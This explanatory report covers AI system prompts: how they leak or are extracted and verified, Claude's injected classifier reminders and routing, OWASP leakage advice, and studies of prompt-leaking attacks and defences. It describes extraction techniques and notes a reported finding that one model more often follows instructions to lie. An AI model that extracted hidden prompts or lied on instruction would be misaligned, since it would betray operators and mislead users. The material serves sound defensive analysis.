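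Users need a clear description of what the safeguard covers, with examples of both permitted and restricted work. Anthropic's original three examples were all of restricted work, which is partly why safety researchers couldn't tell whether the safeguard covered theirs. The chemical-weapons constitution that the company's researchers published in 2025 includes a list of permitted topics, which shows that more detail is possible.

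## What do exposed system prompts show about the guardrails?

People often look in system prompts for details about safeguards that companies haven't published. A prompt shows some of what the company tells the model to do, and Anthropic's prompts have revealed a safeguard that can change Claude's instructions during a conversation. But classifiers run separately from the chat model, so even a complete and authentic prompt may contain nothing about them.

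### How prompts become public

Some providers publish their prompts. Anthropic started in August 2024 with prompts for three models, according to Willison (2024), in *26th August 2024*. For its current models, it publishes only the version of the core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the versions for other chats private. It also publishes no prompt for Claude Code (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, looked at leaked instructions for Claude's tools that Anthropic had left out of an earlier release.

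The company xAI publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but these have also been incomplete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend "politically correct" people. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, reports that this line was not in the prompts xAI had published.

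Other prompts are in open-source code. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, its programming agent, and the French company Mistral does the same for its agent, Vibe. Anyone can read the instructions there, so there is little doubt that they are genuine. They may still be only part of what the model receives, because the provider's servers can add more text.

Users extract the rest by asking the model to repeat its prompt or by intercepting the text that an app sends to the model, as Willison did with Claude Code in October 2025. Interception is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model to repeat the text accurately. Ásgeir Thor Johnson keeps a public collection of prompts on GitHub, and O'Reilly notes that the collection's history lets readers follow each change. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, worked from a copy on GitHub even though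 Anthropic publishes a version of the same prompt.

### How to check a captured prompt

A model asked for its system prompt may paraphrase it, skip parts or make up something plausible. One check is to capture the text several times. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several different ways and got the same text each time. An invented prompt would probably have varied. Matching captures by different people on different accounts would be stronger evidence.

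Extracted prompts that match can still be wrong if they have a common source. One user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the version of Grok that cost $300 a month. Willison noted that the model might have searched the web and repeated the prompt it found for ordinary Grok 4. If so, other users could have got the same wrong text.

Another check is to compare the capture with an official version. A web page titled *Claude Opus 4.7* contains what it calls a leaked prompt, dated April 17, 2026, one day after Anthropic's own version. According to the page, the user wellbeing section comes before the reminders section, whereas it came later in the Sonnet 4.6 prompt. Anthropic's published prompts show the same change.

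The leaked text also opens with three statements that the official version lacks, which identify the assistant as Claude, give the date and describe the chat interface. The first two appear in Anthropic's September 2025 prompt for Sonnet 4.5, so the company may well still use them and leave them out of its archive. The third has no counterpart in that prompt.

This comparison can't rule out forgery, because a forger could copy the official prompt and add a few lines at the top. It confirms only the parts that are already public, and the parts people most want to verify usually have no official version.

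The remaining check is whether the model's behavior matches the text. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer without supplying it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the correct date in French. The model couldn't have learned that day's date in training, so OpenAI was evidently adding hidden text.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what seemed to be that hidden text. It included a setting called "oververbosity", with a value of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. When Willison asked GPT-5 about this setting, the model put it at about 3. But a model with no such setting might have guessed a low number too. Suppose it would have guessed 3 one time in five, while a model with the setting would always report it correctly. The answer then makes the odds that the capture is genuine

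1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

times as high. Someone who had considered the capture as likely to be real as fake should now be about 83% confident in it.

A more distinctive prediction makes a better test. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog. Claude recognises the character as Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent Fable the same request and got the axolotl. Fable might have refused to draw Sonic because of its training, but it is very unlikely to have produced that axolotl without the example.

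### Why the model's own account isn't enough

A model's answer to a question about its own safeguards can be wrong. Its training data usually predates the current version of the product, so its answer is a guess unless its context describes the safeguards.

Leading questions make this worse. When Grok 4 Heavy failed to show its prompt, a user asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and the model answered "Yes." Willison later added that the website might have failed to display formatting tags properly, so the model may have just agreed with the suggestion.

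Sometimes the model's account of its instructions points to something real. Fable 5.1 gave Willison detailed rules for ending an abusive conversation, although the published prompt doesn't mention a tool for ending one. According to its answer, the rules came from separate blocks that the service adds for particular features. This is plausible, because Anthropic admits that other versions of the prompt exist, and the published prompt for Fable 5 did mention the tool. The rules also differed from Fable 5's, which called for a single warning, so the model wasn't just repeating the old prompt. But without a copy of the missing block, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Fable's description is accurate.

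Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also instructs Claude to explain the principle behind a child-safety refusal but not the "detection mechanics", such as which cues it noticed or where the line is. A user who asks why Claude refused will therefore get a deliberately incomplete answer. The rule covers Claude's reasoning as well as its reply. Anthropic is concerned that a precise explanation would teach people how to rephrase the request.

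The system prompt can also make a model less truthful. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that in some circumstances it more often follows system prompt instructions to lie. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model. This is a reason not to rely on the model's own account of its prompts, though it doesn't show that Anthropic instructs the model to lie in its own apps. Willison uses an OpenAI model to summarise changes to Claude's prompts because he doesn't trust Claude to do it.

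### The reminders in Claude's prompts

Anthropic's archive shows when the company began telling Claude about injected reminders. The prompt for Opus 4.1, dated August 5, 2025, doesn't mention them. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 on September 29 and Haiku 4.5 on October 15 that it might forget its instructions in a long conversation and that a reminder might appear at the end of the user's message.

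On November 19, Anthropic updated both prompts and mentioned a classifier for the first time. It told Claude that it might receive a reminder because a message had "triggered a classifier" or because of some other condition. Anthropic may have been sending such reminders earlier without explaining them to the model.

Since January 18, 2026, the list has had six names:

- "cyber_warning" presumably concerns hacking and malicious code.
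- "ip_reminder" presumably concerns intellectual property, such as song lyrics.
- "image_reminder" presumably concerns pictures that users upload.
- "ethics_reminder" has a name too broad to interpret.
- "system_warning" is even less clear.
- "long_conversation_reminder" helps Claude keep to its instructions as a chat gets longer.

The same six names appear in the prompts for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't publish the wording of the reminders in these prompts or explain which reminders need a classifier and which depend on something else, such as the length of the conversation.

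Even this short list shows that Anthropic has a safeguard that works differently from fallback. Suppose a student asks Opus 5 how a computer worm spread through a hospital network. If a classifier fires and the service adds a "cyber_warning", Opus 5 still answers, but it receives an extra instruction first and may give a more guarded answer. The model name on the reply stays the same, as it did with Fable's original hidden safeguard.

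Anthropic's published instructions on reminders neither require nor forbid Claude to tell the user about one. Users can learn from these instructions that reminders exist, but they may not notice when one arrives. The prompt also doesn't show how often reminders arrive or how much they change Claude's answers.

Anthropic can also change a model's ordinary instructions without renaming the model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three versions of the prompt for Opus 5. The October 30 version has rules that the July version lacked, including one on looking up doses of children's medicines and another against asking safety assessment questions when someone may be in a mental health crisis. A test of how Opus 5 handles distress might therefore give different results in August and November, even with the same model and questions.

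Comparing versions of a system prompt shows when a company added or removed a rule, but not why. In Fable 5's prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out or encourage them to keep talking, but it removed those rules from the prompt for Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have decided that the rules were too strict, or it may have made them unnecessary by training the behaviour into the model. Only tests of the two models could show whether users are now more likely to become dependent on Claude.

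### Where Claude's prompts mention routing

Opus 5's prompt does mention routing, in a section called "fable_safeguards_routing". There, Anthropic tells the model that a user may have selected Fable and had their question redirected to Opus 5. This text is part of the general prompt for Opus 5, so it doesn't show whether a redirect happened in a particular conversation. Users who want to know are better off checking the notice and the label on the reply than asking Opus.

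Anthropic also gives Opus 5 a passage to quote or draw on when users ask about this, and says it comes from a company blog post. The passage names Opus 5 as the model that takes over from Fable 5. But when Fable 5 launched, Opus 5 wasn't out yet and Opus 4.8 had that role. Anthropic either edited the post later or changed the quotation.

The November 9 version still includes the launch figure of "less than 5% of sessions", although Anthropic had since made its biology classifier much less sensitive. Opus 5 could therefore give a user outdated information even if it repeated its instructions accurately.

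The section also omits Opus 5.5 from the models a user might have selected. It lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but Opus 5.5 also sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

Fable 5.1's prompt contains less about its safeguards than Opus 5's does. Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 only that it has extra safety measures for "dual-use capabilities". Anthropic has no obvious need to tell Fable 5.1 about the handover, since another model answers the flagged requests.

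In July and October, by contrast, Anthropic told Opus 5 that Fable's extra measures covered biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D", the research and development of language models. When Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, Anthropic dropped LLM R&D from the list. It may have lifted the restriction for the new model or only shortened the description. Readers would need to check the documentation or test Fable 5.2 to find out.

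### How OpenAI's prompts compare

OpenAI's known prompts look very different from Anthropic's, partly because outsiders have mostly seen prompts for specific features. For example, OpenAI's Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 tell the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. This rule, which Willison quoted in April 2026, is about style rather than safety.

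Codex also adds instructions during a task. Its "/goal" command keeps the agent working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Willison found that the feature relies mainly on two prompt files, which Codex adds automatically at the end of a turn. These are much like injected reminders, but their purpose is to manage a long task, so not every injected instruction is a safeguard.

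ChatGPT's study mode is a better-documented case. Willison got the same text repeatedly and could compare it with OpenAI's description of the feature. OpenAI said study mode would encourage active participation and manage how much students have to take in at once. The captured instructions fit this description. In them, OpenAI tells ChatGPT to find out the student's level, use hints and small steps, and avoid doing their homework for them.

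The table compares these texts with Claude's prompts. Three of its rows cover only the passages that Willison quoted.

| Text | How it became public | Safety rules | Style, teaching or tool rules | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Anthropic published it | Child safety, weapons, malicious code, self-harm and reminders | Tone, formatting and product information | Redirects from Fable |
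| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | Anthropic published it | Similar areas, plus illegal drugs | Tone, formatting and product information | None, only "additional safety measures" |
| Codex rule for GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI's open-source code | None in this rule | No irrelevant talk of goblins and other creatures | None in this rule |
| ChatGPT study mode, 2025 | Users asked for it | None in the extract | Steps for teaching, and brevity | None in the extract |
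| GPT-5 through the API, 2025 | A user extracted it | None in the capture | Date, length of answers and output format | None in the capture |

These texts are too different to show whether OpenAI gives its models fewer safety rules than Anthropic does. Anthropic published long general prompts, while the OpenAI texts are a single rule, an extract about teaching and a short capture from the API. The study mode and API captures date from July and August 2025, before users discovered ChatGPT's distress router, so they can't show whether OpenAI mentioned the router in later prompts.

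### What a prompt can't show

When Anthropic first published its prompts, Peter van der Putten, who directs the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, welcomed the decision but told ITPro that people shouldn't overestimate the importance of the system prompt. His caution applies especially to safety routers. The chat model doesn't make the routing decision, so its system prompt doesn't need to include a classifier's weights, threshold or constitution.

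A user can't extract text that the model never received, so if someone gets Claude to state the threshold of its biology classifier, the number is probably made up.

For the same reason, a rule's absence from the prompt doesn't mean that there is no safeguard. In Opus 5's prompt, Anthropic asks for extra caution about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the equivalent sentence of Fable 5.1's prompt, it names only explosives. But Fable, the stronger model, has stricter biology classifiers, which hand many ordinary research questions to Opus 5. Someone who read only the two prompts might wrongly think that Anthropic worries less about biological weapons with Fable.

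A prompt can also be less precise than the safeguards around the model. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safeguards let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Opus 5's published prompt only tells the model not to work on malicious code, including exploits, and doesn't distinguish between source code and compiled programs.

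A system prompt may be of little help in discovering a safeguard. Users found ChatGPT's distress router through a model identifier, the kind of record that Lex analysed. Even a perfect copy of GPT-4o's prompt might have revealed nothing about the router, because another model was answering.

Technical records also have gaps. When a fallback moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to a model that can't read Fable's stored reasoning, the API first removes that reasoning. Anthropic says developers get a report of the removal only if they have turned on a beta option. Without that option, a developer could see that the model had changed but not that the new one had less information.

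The best evidence therefore depends on the safeguard:

| Safeguard | Evidence that could reveal it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | A published or captured prompt, and a test of the behaviour it predicts | Rules in unpublished versions, and how reliably the model follows them |
| Refusal learned in training | Repeated tests through the API without a restrictive system prompt | Which part of the training caused it |
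| Injected reminder | Its name in the prompt, or a capture of the reminder itself | The classifier's threshold, and how often it fires |
| Block by a classifier | The stop reason and category in the API response | The score and the exact boundary |
| Fallback to another Claude model | The notice in the app, the model name and the API's list of attempts | The score and the exact boundary |
| ChatGPT's distress routing | The model identifier, or a statement from OpenAI | The classifier's rules and score |
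| Age-based limits in ChatGPT | The age group shown in the account settings | How much each signal counted |
| Steering or fine-tuning that weakens answers | A disclosure by the provider, or hundreds of comparison tests | Which individual answers it affected |
| A classifier's weights and threshold | Internal documents or an audit with access to the system | Any changes made after the audit |

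## Does exposing a system prompt weaken the guardrails?

A leaked system prompt weakens any guardrail that worked only because users hadn't read the prompt, but a check that runs outside the model still runs after the leak.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks common security risks for developers, applies this principle to chatbots in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control.

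### What OWASP tells developers to do

Some developers put passwords or API keys (codes that give software access to another company's service) in the system prompt so that the model can use them. Anyone who reads the prompt can then use them too. OWASP advises developers to keep credentials in systems that the model can't access directly.

OWASP gives similar advice on access rules. Suppose a prompt states that administrators can change any user's records and relies on the model to determine who is an administrator. OWASP considers a leak of that prompt a smaller problem than using a language model to check permissions at all, since a user may be able to manipulate the model into giving a wrong answer. OWASP recommends using ordinary software for these checks because it gives the same result every time and an auditor can inspect it. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP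 recommends using several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires.

One of OWASP's examples is less convincing. In it, a bank chatbot's prompt mentions a transfer limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that attackers who learn this could get around the limit. That could happen only if the chatbot itself enforces the limit. If the bank's payment system rejects larger transfers, the attacker has learned only a number that the bank probably tells its customers anyway.

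OWASP recommends detecting harmful content outside the model, as safety classifiers do. It also points out that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules by using the service and noting what it refuses, so hiding the text protects less than developers may expect.

OWASP published a new edition of its list on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the entry was renamed "hidden context exposure" to cover anything in the model's context that users aren't meant to see. That would include Claude's injected reminders. In its summary of the new entry, the security company SecureFlag advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of this hidden context.

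### Two services with the same prompt

Two online pharmacies run chatbots on the same model with the same system prompt. The prompt forbids the model from explaining how to get prescription medicines without a prescription or how people misuse painkillers, and from revealing another customer's orders.

The first pharmacy relies on the model to follow its system prompt. The second also has a classifier that checks every question and answer for the two medical topics, and its order database returns only the logged-in customer's orders.

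If someone posts both prompts online, each one shows readers the forbidden topics, the exact wording and any gaps. For instance, readers can see that the second rule covers painkillers but not sleeping pills. They don't learn the classifier's threshold or its detailed rules.

At the first pharmacy, someone who has read the system prompt can now word a request to avoid a rule, or try to persuade the model that the rule doesn't apply. Only the model's training and instructions guard against this. The rule about orders is the weakest, because the model can look up anyone's orders and one convincing lie may get it to break the rule.

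At the second pharmacy, the reader can fool the model in the same way, but the classifier still checks the exchange. The database also does not return another customer's orders, whatever query the model sends.

As an invented example of how much this helps, suppose that 10% of determined attempts get past the model before the leak and 40% afterwards. Suppose also that the classifier misses 5% of harmful exchanges and that its mistakes are independent of the model's.

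| Attempts that succeed | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacy, any rule | 10% | 40% |
| Second pharmacy, medical topics | 0.5% | 2% |
| Second pharmacy, other customers' orders | 0% | 0% |

At both pharmacies, the leak makes an attempt on the medical topics four times as likely to succeed. If an attacker tries 100 times at the second pharmacy, the leak raises the chance of at least one success from about 39% to 87%. The pharmacy would probably see dozens of flags from that account and could close it before an attempt succeeds, but the classifier doesn't make the leak harmless.

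The prompt and the classifier may also fail on the same requests. If the pharmacy trained its classifier on the prompt's list of topics, the classifier may miss questions about sleeping pills too, and attackers who have read the prompt will know to try them. Only the database check is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how anyone words a request.

### How often prompts leak

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 chatbots and agents, 200 from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They found prompt leaks in 1,064 (89%), with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% by platform.

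The team checked suspected leaks with the developer where possible. Otherwise, they required consistent text in at least seven of ten attempts and agreement between two researchers. Consistent text can still be wrong, so the true leak rate may be somewhat lower.

About 52% of the applications that leaked their system prompts had instructions in those prompts not to reveal them. Such instructions clearly fail often, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the applications that didn't leak also had them, so we can't tell from this figure whether the instructions helped.

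Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, but few contained the kind of secret OWASP warns about. About 1.6% exposed credentials or similar access details. In one of these, the developer of a popular travel planner had included the key for a mapping service. Another 0.8%, mostly on one platform, contained their platform's rules for resisting jailbreaks.

System prompts can also leak through the software around the model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), a security advisory, describes how a flaw in Open WebUI, a program for running a private chat service, sent administrators' system prompts to ordinary users. No instruction to the model could have prevented this. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10.

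### What defences cost

Yang and colleagues also compared defences on three small open models, using 50 system prompts, 200 attacks per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. Another language model scored from 1 to 10 how much of the prompt leaked and how good the answers to the ordinary questions were. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
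|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Four other changes to the prompt's text | 5.63 to 7.09 | 7.13 to 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks replies for leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the text with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec, which also replaces the text | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA, which adds learned numbers to the text | 1.40 | 7.13 |

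Replacing the system prompt's text with learned numbers works well against leaks because the model has no text to repeat. But the numbers only approximate the original instructions, so the model follows those instructions less well. PromptKeeper runs outside the model, as OWASP recommends, and still did poorly here. Its method relies on ordinary answers resembling each other more than they do, so it misclassifies many of them as leaks.

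AREA is the team's own method. It keeps the prompt and its instruction not to reveal it, then adds learned numbers after that instruction, much like HiRoute's safety prompts. The team designed it after studying attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes. They calculated

D = A_def ÷ (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention on the defensive instruction and A_adv is the average attention on the attacker's message. D tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, often from the first word of the reply. AREA's numbers push attention back towards the instruction. That this reduces leakage is some evidence that lost attention helps to cause leaks, though the method also trains the model to produce a set refusal, which could explain part of the effect.

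AREA also had the best balance of protection and answer quality on larger models, including some with over 70 billion parameters. The provider has to repeat the training for each prompt, which took about nine minutes on one chip for the small models.

It did worse against a simulated attacker who could make many attempts and choose the best by comparing the results with the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies scored about 0.67 for similarity in meaning to the prompt, and most were paraphrases. This partly protects a company's exact wording, but an attacker who wants to know the rules can use a paraphrase just as well.

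Another approach is to look for a pattern across several questions, since each may seem harmless alone. Nayan (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tested a system called AdvGuard against two automated attacks. AdvGuard kept the rate of exact copies of the prompt to 0.00–0.01 and the rate of matching passages to 0.01–0.09. These measures wouldn't count a paraphrase. An attacker might also avoid detection by spreading the questions over accounts that the service can't link.

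These results show how much of a prompt leaks, not how much easier the guardrails are to break afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker. None of these studies therefore measured anything comparable to the fourfold increase at the two pharmacies.

### The case for secrecy

Keeping a prompt private can slow attackers down. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, treats a leaked prompt as reconnaissance. Attackers who don't have the prompt must find the rules by trial and error, which takes time and gives the provider a chance to notice them.

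A small company's product may also be mostly a prompt for someone else's model, so a competitor who copies the prompt copies much of the product. This reason for keeping a prompt secret is much weaker for Anthropic or OpenAI, because a competitor who copies their prompts still doesn't have their models.

Keeping a prompt secret can also hide boundary cases. Anthropic forbids Claude to reproduce most song lyrics in its prompt for Fable 5.1 and lists several ways people might try to get them, such as pasting in a song line by line and claiming to have written it. Anyone who reads the prompt learns which tricks Anthropic has thought of and can look for others.

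Honest readers can also learn from the list that lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are allowed, so someone who wants a Shakespeare sonnet knows that a refusal is a mistake. And Claude has instructions to resist the tricks that Anthropic has named, so publishing them gives away less than publishing a classifier's threshold would.

Secrecy is also of little use unless it lasts. The leak rate in Yang and colleagues' study was 89%, so the developers should have expected strangers to read their prompts. Delaying exposure may still help for a few weeks while a provider tests a new rule, but it doesn't replace enforcing the rule.

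### The case for publication

Developers need to know what instructions the model receives besides their own. Willison asked OpenAI to document the hidden text in GPT-5's API, writing, "I want to know everything that is being fed into the model". Without documentation, a developer might mistake the answer length OpenAI sets in that text for the model's natural style.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, such as the outdated fallback figure in Opus 5's prompt. They can find mistakes in leaked prompts too, but they first have to establish that the text is genuine.

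Dated versions of a system prompt leave a record of changes. Willison keeps a searchable history of Anthropic's prompts, where he found that the long section on lyrics was new in Fable 5.1. Anthropic had added it within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company over lyrics in its training data, and he suspects a connection. He also ran a script over every earlier prompt and found that Fable 5.1's was the first to refer users to outside websites, all three of which offer advice on reducing the harm from drugs.

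A company can publish changes to its system prompt to explain how it is trying to fix a problem. In July 2025, Grok was searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI posted the new instructions meant to stop this, so Willison (2025) could quote the exact change and users could test whether it worked.

### What the companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies. Only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading chat systems, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI released model weights, so anyone running those models could write their own prompt, but they didn't disclose the prompts on their own chat services. The institute's November update found no published prompts for the leading models from DeepSeek, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) or Alibaba.

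| Company | What it has published | What it has left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated core prompts for the Claude apps | Versions used with web search, instructions for tools and features, and the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok's chat service and its features on X, and text added to API requests | Some of the text it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts |
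| OpenAI | Instructions in the code of its Codex agent | ChatGPT's main prompt and the text added to GPT-5 API requests |
| Google DeepMind | None for its leading models, as of July 2025 | The prompts for those models |

xAI's list was in one way more complete than Anthropic's, because it included text that the company adds to developers' requests. But xAI seems to have stopped updating it. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, a page that tracks the collection, put the last change at about six months before late May 2026. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat systems. xAI did release the full code of its programming agent that July, after users found that the agent could upload their private files, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reported.

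OpenAI doesn't publish its system prompts, but Willison wrote in 2025 that the company mostly didn't seem to stop ChatGPT from revealing them, although the hidden text in the API was harder to get from GPT-5. Users can therefore often read the instructions, but they don't get an official copy or a dated history.

xAI began publishing because of a change that nobody had approved. In May 2025, Grok's bot on X started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said an employee had altered the prompt without authorisation, and Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the change had bypassed the company's usual review. A published collection that staff update by hand wouldn't necessarily reveal a change like that, because an employee who avoids the review can also leave the public copy alone. After the antisemitic posts two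 months later, Willison suggested that xAI update the collection automatically whenever it puts a new prompt into use.
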